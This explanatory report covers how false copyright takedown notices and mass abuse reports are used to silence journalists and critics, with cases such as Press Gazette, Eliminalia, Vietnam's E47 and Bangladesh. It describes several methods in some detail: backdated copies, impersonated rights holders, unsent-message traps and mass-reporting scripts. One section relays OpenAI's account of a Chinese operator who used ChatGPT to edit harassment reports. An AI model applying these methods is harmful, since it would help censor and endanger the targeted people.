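# Automated abuse reports and takedown notices as a tool for suppressing critics

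## How does a complaint take something off the internet?

A complaint is any request to remove online content, restrict an account or disable a site. Anyone can make one, and the companies that receive complaints often act on them before checking whether they are true. In June 2026, someone using the name DRF Corporation sent Google a copyright complaint about a story in Press Gazette, a British publication that covers the news business. The complainant claimed that the story was a copy of a Reddit post, although the post was about a different subject, and Google removed the story from its search results. Waugh (2026) reported in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that Google never notified Press Gazette. Search specialists who were following the story told the publication about the removal, and Google restored the story after a few days.

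Most complaints are legitimate. Google told Press Gazette that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. But dishonest complainants use the same forms as people reporting the many things that should come down, such as pirated books and fake bank login pages.

### Three kinds of complaint

A takedown notice is a formal legal request to remove online material, most often over copyright. It goes to whoever stores the material or links to it, such as a video site, a blog host or a search engine.

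A platform report is a user's complaint that a post or account breaks the platform's own rules. It goes only to the platform.

An abuse complaint accuses a site of something harmful or illegal, such as phishing (collecting passwords by posing as a bank or other trusted organization). The complainant can send it to the web host that rents the site its server space, to the registrar that manages its domain name, or to a filtering service that keeps lists of dangerous sites for browsers and office networks to block.

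The effect on the target depends heavily on who receives the complaint. A video site can take down one clip and leave the rest. A registrar holds none of the content, so it can only disable the domain name, which makes every page at that address unreachable.

### The bargain in US copyright law

Takedown notices have the most detailed rules of the three, and those rules follow a pattern set in the United States. In the early 1990s it was unclear how far a company was liable for what its users posted. In 1993 a court held the operator of a computer bulletin board liable for Playboy photographs that a subscriber had uploaded, although the operator said he had removed them as soon as he found out. Two years later another court let a claim go ahead against Netcom, which had only supplied a bulletin board with its internet connection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report*, a 2020 review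 of the law, describes providers who feared being "sued out of existence" and a 1995 government white paper that presented holding them liable as the best policy.

Under Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (the DMCA), an online service that meets certain conditions owes no damages for its users' copyright infringements. This protection is called a safe harbour. One condition is that services that host, cache or link to material remove it when a copyright owner properly notifies them. This condition does not apply to companies that only carry traffic.

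Responding to a takedown notice is always voluntary, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's public guidance page *Section 512 of Title 17*, though people often describe removal as a duty. A host that ignores a notice gives up its protection and risks a lawsuit, in which the copyright owner would still have to prove that the host was liable. Large services mostly comply to keep the protection.

### The DMCA process, step by step

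Where a service stores material for its users, the process has five steps.

1. **Notice.** The complainant writes to the agent whom the service has designated to receive notices.
2. **Removal.** The service must remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously". The statute gives no number of hours, and the Copyright Office expects large services to be quicker than small ones.
3. **Telling the user.** The service must take reasonable steps to tell the user promptly that it has removed the material.
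4. **Counter-notice.** A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a formal reply asking for the material back. The service passes a copy to the complainant.
5. **Restoration or lawsuit.** The service must restore the material no sooner than 10 and no later than 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice, unless the complainant reports having gone to court to stop the user.

So a target who replies within the hour still loses the material for at least two weeks, if the service follows the timetable.

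Section 512(c)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, the federal copyright statute, sets out what a notice must contain. The complainant has to supply "substantially" the following:

- a physical or electronic signature
- the copyrighted work at issue, or a representative list if there are several on one site
- the material complained of, with enough information to find it
- contact details
- a statement of good-faith belief that the copyright owner, the owner's agent or the law has not authorised the use
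- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the complainant has authority to act for the owner

The complainant doesn't have to provide evidence, such as a copy of the original work, proof of ownership or identification, or to have registered the copyright. If a notice is incomplete but identifies the copyrighted work and the material complained about, and gives contact details, the service has to make some effort to get the missing information before it can disregard the notice.

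Notices can also lead to a target losing their account or their anonymity. To keep the safe harbour, a service must have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers", a term the Copyright Office reads to include users who have repeatedly had material taken down, even if no court has ruled against them. To identify an anonymous poster, a complainant can take a copy of the notice to the clerk of a federal court, with a sworn declaration that the purpose is to identify an alleged infringer and that the information will be used only to protect copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues a subpoena, and the service must hand over the identifying information it has.

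### What the complainant swears to

The perjury clause in a DMCA notice covers only the complainant's declaration "that the complaining party is authorized to act" for the owner of the right at issue. The claim that hurts the target, that the material infringes, is made only as a statement of good-faith belief. The notice must also state that its information is accurate, but that statement comes before the words about perjury, and on the natural reading they don't cover it.

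A stranger who signs a notice in the name of a film company that never hired them makes a false statement under penalty of perjury. If the film company itself complains about a hostile review that copied nothing, its sworn statement is true because it does own the film, and the false claim of infringement is in the unsworn part of the notice. Courtney Radsch, who studies media policy at the Open Markets Institute, a US think tank, told Waugh that filing a false claim is a felony, but the wording of section 512 supports that only when the lie is about authority. For lies about infringement, the section has a separate civil remedy under which anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes is liable for the resulting damages.

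A counter-notice requires the target to swear to more than the complainant does. The target must state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the material was removed because of a mistake or misidentification, which is a claim about the merits of the dispute. The target must also give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, even if they live abroad. The service forwards a copy to the complainant, who therefore gets those details.

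### Delisting by a search engine

DRF Corporation sent its complaint to Google rather than to Press Gazette's web host. A search engine doesn't host the publisher's story, so it can only delist the page, which means removing the link from its results while the page stays online.

A delisted page still opens for anyone who has the address, and other search engines may still show it. When an article by the Freedom of the Press Foundation disappeared from Google, it was still the first result on DuckDuckGo and Bing for its exact headline. Someone had abused a feature of Google's search rather than sent a copyright notice, but the effect was the same. Delisting does the most harm to pages that readers find through search. A newspaper's front-page story will still reach readers, but an old investigation that people find mainly by searching for a name may lose most of them.

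The owner of a delisted page also has weaker rights than the user of a host. The duties to notify the user and restore material on a timetable apply only to material a service stores for its own subscribers, and a news site is not Google's subscriber. Google says it often doesn't know who owns a page or how to reach them. It notifies owners who have registered with Search Console, its free tool for website owners. It also sends copies of qualifying requests to Lumen, a public archive of removal requests that began at Harvard. Owners can look up requests there, but they would first have to suspect that a page had been delisted.

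Google accepts counter-notices for search, but says only that it "may" reinstate the link. It sets no timetable, so the wait can be short or long. Press Gazette's story came back sooner than a host following the statute would have restored it. But the Helsinki Times (2026) complained in October that false notices had kept its pages out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices sat in a queue.

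Google says it takes about six hours on average to process a delisting notice, and describes its review as a check that the notice is complete and has no other problems. It also accepts notices for pages that are not in its index, to keep them out of future results. Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* found that Google's public counter had stood at 17.9 billion reported web addresses since May 2026, and that complainants had reported another 3.4 billion by December. Book publishers looking for pirated copies account for much of the recent growth.

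### Private rules, and two newer laws

A platform report doesn't follow the DMCA process. The user typically picks a reason from a menu, without swearing to anything, and the platform's moderators or software decide whether the post breaks the company's own rules. The DMCA's counter-notice and timetable don't apply, so the target can generally appeal only if the platform or local law allows it. A platform can ban insults or nudity that the law allows, so an accurate report can take down a lawful post. Abuse complaints to hosts and registrars work in a broadly similar way, with the company judging them largely by its terms of service rather than by a statute.

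The European Union has a legal notice process that reaches well beyond copyright. Article 16 of its Digital Services Act (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 16 DSA*) requires hosting services to let "any individual or entity" notify them of content that the person considers illegal. The host must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and users can challenge a decision to restrict their content (Crowell & Moring, *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*, 2024). A European user who objects to a post may therefore be able both to report it under the platform's rules and to send the same site a legal notice. The legal route has not always been easy to use, and Holznagel (2024) argued in *Follow Me to Unregulated Waters!* that some major platforms were breaking the Act's rules on it.

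The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets people demand that platforms remove intimate images of them, real or AI-made, published without their consent. The DMCA is poorly suited to such cases because the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, who is often not the person pictured. Platforms have 48 hours to comply with a valid request, and the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, has enforced this requirement since 19 May 2026. The request needs a signature and a brief statement of good faith, but no declaration under penalty of perjury, and the Act provides no counter-notice.

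### False, mistaken and valid complaints

A complaint is valid if its central claim is true and the law or the platform's rules call for removal. It is false if the person who files it knows the central claim is untrue. It is mistaken if it is wrong through error or carelessness, without intent to deceive.

Some of the requests that Google has refused show how hard it can be to tell an honest mistake from deliberate abuse. A major film studio asked Google to delist the IMDb page for one of its own films, almost certainly by mistake. A British driving school asked for the removal of a competitor's home page because the competitor had copied an alphabetical list of the places where it taught. The school may have believed that it owned the list, or it may have wanted fewer competitors. Google could reject the request without knowing which, but nobody could tell from the form alone whether the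 school had lied.

That difference matters in US law because the civil remedy applies only to people who misrepresent *knowingly*. Gedlu (2026), in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, reports that a federal court in Massachusetts accepted a copyright holder's subjective belief in infringement as enough to avoid liability, even if that belief is unreasonable and self-serving. (Gedlu writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represents the losing side and plans to appeal.) The difference also affects the statistics. A researcher who compares notices with the pages they target can count the notices that are wrong, but that count includes both liars and careless senders, so it should not be read as a measure of censorship.

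A complaint's motive is separate from its validity. A politician who owns a campaign film and reports a critic for posting a pirated copy of the whole thing has probably filed a valid complaint, even if the aim was to silence the critic. If the critic used twenty seconds of the film to make a point about it, the complaint may well be invalid, because US law permits some unlicensed copying for criticism and news reporting as fair use, but the notice would look much the same.

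Measures that stop dishonest complaints may do little to prevent careless ones. An identity check might stop a stranger from posing as a film company, but it wouldn't stop the studio that reported its own IMDb page, because that studio gave its real identity. Better matching software could catch the studio's mistake but still miss a forger who planted a backdated copy of the article and claimed it was the original. Each extra check also burdens people with valid complaints, and someone trying to get an intimate picture taken down has more to lose from a week's delay than a film studio does.

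## How have copyright notices been used against journalists and critics?

DRF Corporation's notice was the second of 2026 against Press Gazette's reporting on Clickout Media, a British firm that buys news websites and uses their good standing with Google to promote online casinos. Press Gazette published an investigation of the firm on 25 March, and within days the article had disappeared from Google's results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, traced the removal to a notice from the "US Hub" of an unnamed private entity. The sender accused Press Gazette of copying "our entire content word for word" and gave as the original a 2024 article in the technology site The Verge. The Verge hadn't complained. Its article covered a related subject, Google's crackdown on manipulative search tactics, but Press Gazette had done its own reporting.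 Google also delisted a follow-up on the trade site Search Engine Land after a similar notice.

The June notice targeted a story about AI-generated reporters on sports sites that Clickout had bought. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* that the supposed original was a month-old Reddit post about online casinos, which had since disappeared. The March and June notices share some wording, such as "including all images, which are solely owned by our company". One person may have sent both, or two people may have used the same template. The June notice was one of more than 10,000 requests that Waugh found under the DRF name. Nobody has published how many of them were false or how many Google accepted.

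Accounts differ on how long the stories were missing, mainly because they count from different moments. Waugh says "a few days" for both. Search Engine Journal's *Google's DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* puts the March restoration within about a day of Press Gazette contacting Google. Both accounts fit the dates. Press Gazette published the story on 25 March, reported its removal on 30 March and had it back on 31 March, so it was missing for at most six days. The June story was back by 2 July, two days after Press Gazette reported it missing. Both restorations were fast, and Search Engine Journal points out that a news organisation can draw public attention to a removal in a way that most sites can't. Helsinki Times, whose missing pages included consumer guides rather than exposés, waited months.

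Nobody has publicly identified the sender of either notice. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) left readers to infer who had a motive to remove the March investigation, but acknowledged that motive wasn't proof. PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns* adds that the notices came within days of Google dropping several Clickout sites from its results. Motive and timing are the only evidence against the company, and they don't show that it sent the notices or paid for them. The coverage could also have hurt casinos and other marketers who use the same tactics.

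### Invented and borrowed owners

Both Press Gazette notices would have failed if anyone had compared the two texts. A sender can prepare for that check by posing as the real copyright owner. In March 2025 Investigate Europe, a cross-border reporting group, and its media partners linked the gambling company Soft2bet to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. In *Frivolous Google copyright claims 'censor' Investigate Europe gambling exposé*, Peigné (2025) counted more than 50 false notices sent to Google in the following weeks. In 39 of them the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused the group's partners, or others who quoted the findings, of copying its work. A reviewer who compared the pages would have found a real original and an accused page that resembled it.

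After false copyright notices, Google delisted articles from an investigation into Soft2bet by Investigate Europe's partners Delfi in Estonia, Frontstory in Poland, Reporters United in Greece and Amphora Media in Malta. It never delisted Investigate Europe's own version. The partners got their articles restored by filing counter-notices, but more false notices soon arrived. Six days before the notice against Delfi, someone had bought promotional content about Soft2bet on Delfi's site, so readers searching for Delfi's coverage of the company would have found the promotion and not the investigation. Soft2bet didn't respond to questions about the notices. Google told Investigate Europe that it generally gives senders' details only to law enforcement. The perjury clause in a DMCA notice clearly covers posing as the copyright owner, but a prosecutor would still need to identify the sender.

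In Central Asia, journalists have lost whole accounts to complaints from people using someone else's name. *From prosecutions to bans and spurious copyright claims* (2026), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes a wave of attacks since January on the accounts of more than a dozen leading Kazakh journalists and outlets. The attacks intensified before the August election. Reporters Without Borders, another press-freedom group, found that senders had posed as representatives of L'Oréal and Giorgio Armani. *Fraudulent Copyright Claims Are Silencing Kazakh and Uzbek Journalists* (Zukas, 2026) summarises the group's findings. Between January and April, Facebook removed hundreds of posts by two Kazakh outlets, Respublika and BASE, after copyright and trademark complaints from disposable email addresses. Someone also created an email address in one Uzbek journalist's name and used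 it to complain about another. The impersonated journalist reported this to Facebook and received no reply.

Some copyright complaints are filed in the names of real people who seem to know nothing about them. YouTube removed the channel of a France-based rights group, the Association for Human Rights in Central Asia, on 23 January 2026 after three copyright notices. The association (2026) says that two of the named complainants have confirmed that they filed nothing. Other complaints come from accounts that exist only briefly. The Kazakh journalist Lukpan Akhmedyarov lost his YouTube channel in 2025 over music samples in his videos. He told RFE/RL (2025) that the complainant's own channel was only days old, and that the complainant's account vanished soon after his channel came down. That complaint may have had some basis, since music samples can infringe copyright. It is harder to see a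 basis for the complaint against Diana Okremova, the head of a Kazakh media-law group. Facebook suspended her account over a post she had written to announce a court case against the Ministry of Culture.

### Backdated copies

A sender who has no original work to cite can fabricate one by copying a critical article onto another site under a false earlier date, then complaining that the real article is the copy. The sender usually deletes the fake original afterwards, so a successful notice leaves the article on neither site. Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, the archive of removal requests, described this method in a study quoted in Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022).

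Several people did this in 2023 to Byline Times, a British investigative site, over its reporting on Russia. Waugh says the notices came repeatedly but names no senders. A notice sent to a host can take down much more than one article. Mike Burgersburg wrote critically about cryptocurrency on Substack, a service that hosts newsletters. According to Masson, writing for a Canadian law school's blog, a company called UNFT News republished those articles with false dates, and after several notices Burgersburg's entire blog went offline in July 2022. Substack eventually reinstated it.

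In Tanzania, a network of pro-government accounts targeted activists on Twitter (now X). It copied their tweets onto a WordPress site, backdated the copies and sent Twitter copyright complaints. Twitter took down the tweets and suspended two of the activists. Once it learned of the scheme, it restored their accounts and passed information about the network to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. The network's accounts averaged only nine followers each, but they didn't need followers to file complaints.

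One forged page carried a publication time of 2:19 pm on 27 September, but its source code recorded the last edit at 2:21 pm on 2 October. Someone had evidently created the page on 2 October, then changed the date but forgotten to change the time.

People who backdate stolen posts to support false copyright claims make mistakes often enough to help their targets. In 2021, a site called Bella copied a post from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams, and then used a copyright notice to have Google remove the original. Writer Beware's *The Case of the Purloined Blog Post* shows why Bella's dates were not credible. Some of Bella's posts were dated 2014, two years before its domain name existed, and the image in the stolen post was uploaded on the day of the notice. Targets can also check an independent web archive, which may have a record of the copy if it really is older.

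Another sign of abuse is that several parties claim to own the same article. After Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, criticised a public relations firm, two companies that don't appear to exist each told Google that they owned the article, and each pointed to a different copy. Google restored the article after a counter-notice. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) then searched Lumen's archive for an odd phrase in the notices, "completely infringing", and found 180 notices with identical text, all from "Media Corporations" with names that looked randomly generated. The material targeted included allegations of sexual misconduct, lists of Texas court cases and news that a solicitor had failed to overturn a professional ban.

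The solicitor and the firms in that last story denied any part in the notices. Tax Policy Associates believed them, partly because the timing made little sense. The case suggests that the obvious beneficiary of a notice may not be the one who sent it.

### The Lumen study and Eliminalia

Tewari's 2022 study is the best evidence that backdating is an organised business. She found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use backdating. They came from just 30 senders and targeted 550 domains, most of them news sites. The targeted articles were mostly about corruption, sexual harassment and other misconduct by the same set of people.

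The number of articles removed was much smaller. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) reports that Tewari, apparently in the same study, found that senders had wrongly had more than 300 articles taken down. Many of the notices presumably failed or targeted the same articles repeatedly. A paying client may not mind those failures, though, if a later notice succeeds.

Rueckert reported on Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation management firm that people pay to improve what others find about them online. Reporters from the group Forbidden Stories and its partners worked from nearly 50,000 leaked company documents, which named around 1,500 current and former clients. The leak connects particular notices to the people who paid for them, which is almost never possible.

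The clearest example is Página 66, a small news site in the Mexican state of Campeche. In January 2018, its reporter Daniel Sánchez published an investigation of a surveillance company that the state's governor had contracted. That August, Sánchez began getting calls and texts from supposed lawyers. An email arrived about two years after publication, citing European data protection law and signed by a "Compliance Department" of the European Union. When that failed too, someone sent a copyright notice to DigitalOcean, the American company that hosted the site, with a backdated copy of the article as proof. DigitalOcean told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the site. He appealed without success and took the article down. When he looked into restoring it, he found he would have to appear in an Arizona court, which he couldn't afford.

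The leaked files show that the founder of the surveillance company's parent group had hired Eliminalia to get rid of 13 articles, including this one. The man whose name was on the notice said he had known nothing about it.

In *Dark Ops Undercovered*, Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that hosts independent media, matched Eliminalia's domain names against Lumen's archive and found 92 complaints between May 2019 and March 2021 that relied on 16 cloned news sites. One clone carried a copy of a Chilean radio station's report on doctors who took part in torture under Pinochet. The copy was dated 2013, but Eliminalia had registered the domain in 2019. For 72% of the complaints, the original article was still online when Qurium checked. Most of these complaints went to Google, though, which can remove a page from search results even if the page stays online.

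Not every client had something shameful to hide. One was a pilot accused of working with drug cartels. The authorities later dropped all charges, and the pilot told the reporters that the original complaint was false and political. Someone in that position may have a fair claim under European data protection law to have old search results removed, but when a forged copyright notice is used instead, nobody weighs that claim against the public's interest in the story.

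Shortly before the 2023 investigation was published, Eliminalia changed its name to Idata Protection. An employee at its Barcelona office told visiting reporters that "we belong to Eliminalia". A year later, Tax Policy Associates publicly questioned why the Spanish authorities hadn't prosecuted the firm. The method remained in use after the investigation. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Lumen began, lists a 2024 finding of a coordinated campaign of fraudulent notices against articles about a Russian Olympian. Some of the Soft2bet notices in 2025 relied on backdated Tumblr posts.

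### Real owners and lawful quotation

In Nicaragua, media outlets received takedown notices for publishing speeches by President Daniel Ortega, on the ground that they didn't own the copyright. They may well not have owned it, but the notices omitted that news organisations can often use such material without owning it, especially when the speaker is a head of state. Waugh, relying on the campaign group Access Now, reports that the videos were eventually restored. Courtney Radsch, who worked with two of the journalists affected, says that their archives were also taken down.

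Quotation is also the central issue in the dispute over Channel 781, the citizen journalists who lost in the Massachusetts federal court. Radsch mentions reports of American police playing popular songs during arrests so that platforms' filters may block bystanders' videos for containing copyrighted music.

Abusive notices are hardest to tell from honest ones when the sender owns the copyright and the video does use the clip. A forged date leaves traces, but a notice like this may contain no false statement. Someone has to watch the video and judge how much of the original it used and for what purpose, and a reviewer can wrongly accept or wrongly reject the notice.

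### Clients and prices

Targets usually suspect whoever they were reporting on. When they suspect a government, the public evidence is rarely more than the choice of targets. In Kazakhstan, for example, fake accounts filed copyright complaints against reporting by Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, about a company with links to the president's relatives. RFE/RL reported that Meta removed the posts and Google delisted the articles. Few people outside the president's circle seem to have had a motive to file the complaints. But the culture minister says that her ministry doesn't block journalists and that the blocks were meant to discredit the state, and nobody has published proof of who ordered the complaints.

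According to Az-Netwatch, Meta blocked the Instagram pages of Abzas Media and Toplum TV, two Azerbaijani outlets in exile, in late August 2026 after a series of copyright complaints. Caucasian Knot's *Complaints about copyright led to the blocking of the pages* (2026) reports that the outlets' editors see a coordinated campaign and link it to the authorities. Access Now counts Tanzania among the governments that use false notices, but the investigation of the Twitter network couldn't establish that the Tanzanian government ran it.

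Clients are hard to find partly because they buy through middlemen. In summer 2026 YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, an investigative outlet in Georgia, after copyright claims against three videos, one about a politician's wife and her Hermès handbags. *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), recounts how a reporter posing as a customer wrote to one complainant's email address and got a quote. The seller, who said he worked from India, admitted taking down the channel but said he didn't know who had wanted it gone, because the order had come through another vendor. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the claims for $380 a video. YouTube restored the channel.

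Another seller allegedly tried to get paid by both sides. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a Florida lawsuit between two publishers of dog photography books. The plaintiff says a contractor used the plaintiff's own name to file six copyright notices against its Instagram posts. He then allegedly offered to withdraw them if the plaintiff took its pages offline for 30 hours, long enough for him to show his client a result and collect his fee. No court has tested the allegations. The same service would work just as well against a newspaper, though commercial rivals are probably a large part of this market. Google's 2023 suit against Nguyen Van Duc also concerned competitors.

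| Seller | What the buyer pays for | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers on Fiverr | One takedown request | From about €20 | Waugh |
| "Fix My Brand" (alleged) | A ban on one business's Facebook and Instagram accounts | About $1,000 | Van der Sar |
| Seller in the Monitori case | Removal of a channel | $3,000 to $5,000 | OCCRP |
| Eliminalia, for its client in the Página 66 case | Removal of 13 articles and three search terms | More than €12,000 | Rueckert |

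An author whose books have been pirated might reasonably pay a freelancer on Fiverr €20 to fill in the takedown form. But one advertisement that Waugh quotes offers to "mass report" and remove "defamatory" links through DMCA notices. Defamation has nothing to do with copyright, so a customer who answers that advertisement is probably not trying to stop piracy.

### By hand or by software

People did some of this by hand. Someone in the Tanzanian network typed in the false dates. Página 66 received weekly calls and messages before the notice arrived, and the Monitori seller haggled over WhatsApp about three claims.

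Eliminalia's operation was partly automated. Its cloned sites automatically copied new stories, several times an hour for two outlets that Qurium hosts, and left out those its clients disliked. But Qurium received only 92 complaints over almost two years, about one a week, so an employee could easily have written them.

The evidence for automated filing is mostly indirect. Tax Policy Associates inferred it from identical wording and made-up company names, and the Berkman Klein Center describes the Olympian campaign as only "potentially" automated. Identical wording alone shows little more than copying and pasting, so nobody can say how the sender of the March notice against Press Gazette produced it. Speed and volume are better signs. Zukas reports that Instagram suspended Eltuzar Media, an Uzbek outlet in exile, after someone filed fraudulent copyright complaints in under a minute. DRF's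 10,000 requests would also be hard to type by hand, although publishers with real piracy problems use software to file far more than that.

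## How have abuse reports been used to shut critics' accounts and websites?

Abuse reports to platforms are even easier to file than copyright notices because they need no signature. The fullest description of people filing thousands of these reports comes from someone who seems to have worked for the Chinese police and who used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company had banned and linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked the model to edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. These documents referred to more than 100 tactics, including getting dissidents' accounts shut by reporting them for invented violations.

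### What the Chinese operators said they did

One target was Hui Bo, a critic of the party who posts on X. According to the user, operators posted abuse under Hui's tweets until he argued back, then reported his replies thousands of times as rule violations. They hoped to trigger X's automated systems, and claimed that X restricted his account as a result. They also claimed to have created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find the fakes.

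Provoking Hui first would have made the reports harder to dismiss, because a moderator who opened one would find a real and possibly angry reply and might not see the abuse that came before it. Some reports could have been accurate, if Hui lost his temper badly enough.

The user also described a campaign against @xu96175836, a pro-Taiwan account on X. Operators said they had used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments, send its owner terrorist images and file false reports. The user suggested that some false reports included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. Separately, the user quoted a Chinese security official as saying that operators had forged US county court papers and submitted them to a social media platform to seek a takedown. The official said the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential.

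ChatGPT refused to help the user with a different operation, a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user asked for help planning it in mid-October 2025, the month she became prime minister. The plan included using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints that seemed to come from foreign residents. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had evidently gone ahead without its help.

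OpenAI doesn't describe ChatGPT writing or sending any of the false platform reports. The user said that the operators relied mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. They reportedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents. OpenAI couldn't confirm any of these claims. If they are true, a refusal or a ban by one AI company would have hindered the operators only slightly.

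### What OpenAI could confirm

OpenAI's investigators compared the user's claims with what they could find online.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found | What it couldn't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of reports led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | X was restricting the account on 29 November 2025 | Whether anyone sent the reports, or whether they caused the restriction |
| Dozens of fake accounts hid Hui's real one | Accounts with his name and picture came up in searches instead of his | Who created them |
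| Operators harassed and falsely reported @xu96175836 | The account was still active on 30 November 2025 | Whether anyone filed the false reports |
| AI-generated screenshots accompanied some false reports | No public trace | The whole claim |
| Operators gave a platform forged US court papers | No public trace | The whole claim, including which platform received them |

Some of the user's other claims are better supported. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 on a rumour that he had died. Investigators also found a rare hashtag from the campaign against Takaichi on several sites. The user therefore probably knew about real operations. But a false abuse report leaves no public trace, so only the platform that received it can confirm that it exists.

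Officials who write up their own unit's work also have a reason to exaggerate it. The user claimed that the operations had got some dissidents' accounts taken down. The operators also claimed to have attacked Li Ying, a better-known dissident who posts as "Teacher Li". Both his account and Hui's were still active on 30 November 2025. Readers could still see Hui's posts by clicking through X's warning page. That is a much smaller success for the operators than removing him, although the warning may put off people who don't already know him.

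CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that all this comes from a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI estimated that the operations employ at least hundreds of people, based on the same user's statement that one province alone had 300 operators.

### Vietnam, from 2014

People were mass reporting dissidents long before they had chatbots to help. An early account, Global Voices' *Vietnamese government opinion shapers target activist Facebook pages* (2014), published on 18 July, describes well-known Vietnamese activists who suddenly couldn't log in to Facebook and blamed "opinion shapers", people who promote the government's views online. Radio Free Asia published *Vietnam Blocks Dissident Facebook Pages Through Fake Abuse Reports* (2014) three days later.

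The count of 44 journalists and activists who lost accounts comes from The Verge's *Facebook's Report Abuse button has become a tool of global oppression*, published that September. The article attributes the figure to unnamed Vietnamese groups. Vu (2014), writing for the group Defend the Defenders in August, reported that over a hundred activists couldn't log in, and the journalist Pham Doan Trang told The Verge that attackers had taken down hundreds of pages. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since some count people and one counts pages, but nobody seems to have checked them.

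The Verge saw the instructions for one raid, on a news site called Khmer Krom News. "Don't comment. Don't curse. Just report them," the organiser wrote. One participant replied that he had set up dozens of accounts for it. In a screenshot that a journalist gave to Radio Free Asia, another attacker boasted of using 5,000 accounts to bring down the main page of Viet Tan, a pro-democracy party, and almost 200,000 to bring down its replacement within five hours. Viet Tan confirmed an attack in June, but the account numbers are only the attacker's claim. Facebook helped the party recover its accounts, and The Verge found that most of the affected sites eventually came back.

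Six years later, a reporter got inside one of these groups. The Intercept's *Facebook Lets Vietnam's Cyberarmy Target Dissidents, Rejecting a Celebrity's Plea* (2020) describes E47, a private Facebook group with more than 3,400 members, including police officers and soldiers using their own names. A member would post a link to a target, often with a red X drawn over the person's picture. One set of instructions was to give the page one star, flag its posts as threats of violence or suicide, and then report the page itself as spam. In other raids, members also posted violent or pornographic comments on the target's page and reported the page for them.

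E47's members also passed critics' details to the police, so their targets risked more than losing a page. A court later sentenced one of the group's targets to eight years in prison over his livestreams, although The Intercept doesn't show that E47 caused his arrest.

The Vietnamese singer and activist Mai Khoi took evidence about E47 to Facebook in 2018. The following year, a Facebook manager told her that the company had reviewed accounts E47 had targeted and found them "correctly actioned" for breaking its rules. Facebook also declined to act against the group, because its policy on coordinated abuse required fake identities and many of E47's members used real ones. Facebook may have been right about some of the accounts, since a page full of pornographic comments would break the rules no matter who posted them. But it gave Mai Khoi no details of individual cases, so she could not check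 this.

### Suspended after a message disappeared

In Bangladesh in May 2026, strangers seem to have planted the offending material in private messages. *Send. Unsent. Suspended*, by Dismislab, a Bangladeshi group that investigates online disinformation, examines the cases of five journalists and activists who lost their Facebook accounts on 21 and 22 May. Each had received messages on Facebook Messenger from an unfamiliar profile, which quickly withdrew them, often several times. Facebook suspended their accounts soon afterwards, in one case within two or three minutes.

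Meta, which owns Facebook, told three of them that they had broken its rules on adult sexual solicitation, and told a fourth that the reason was human exploitation. The activist Zayan Ahmed Rony had read enough of one message to see it was sexual, and hadn't replied. The journalist Zyma Islam lost her account in May and again on 30 June, each time after the same profile contacted her. She recovered it on 10 July.

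Dismislab found about a dozen tutorial videos that taught much the same method: send the target a message that breaks the rules, withdraw it, then report the conversation to Meta. It is unclear why Meta would punish the recipient, but one possible reason is a rule that lets it remove accounts for "interactions with other violating accounts", which an automated system could apply to someone who had only opened a message.

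Dismislab couldn't establish that anyone had reported the five conversations or that software had made the decisions, and Meta didn't answer its questions. A Facebook network that supports the Awami League, the party ousted from government in 2024, claimed responsibility for a wider campaign of takedowns, but Dismislab couldn't verify this. However, five people independently described the same sequence as the tutorials, and Meta gave four of them a reason that matched the kind of text the tutorials recommend. The tutorials' method is therefore a more likely explanation than coincidence.

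Meta has a reason to act quickly on such messages, because some come from people selling sex or recruiting victims. It expanded its use of AI enforcement in March 2026, and said that its systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Even if both figures are right, the system could still be easy to fool with a message written for that purpose.

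### Reports for profit

Many of the people who file false reports have no quarrel with the target. In *The Insta-mafia*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, Kayser-Bril (2021) followed a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. They each used free scripts and several Instagram accounts, so one person could report a user hundreds of times in a few clicks. They usually reported users for spam, impersonation or "suicide or self-injury".

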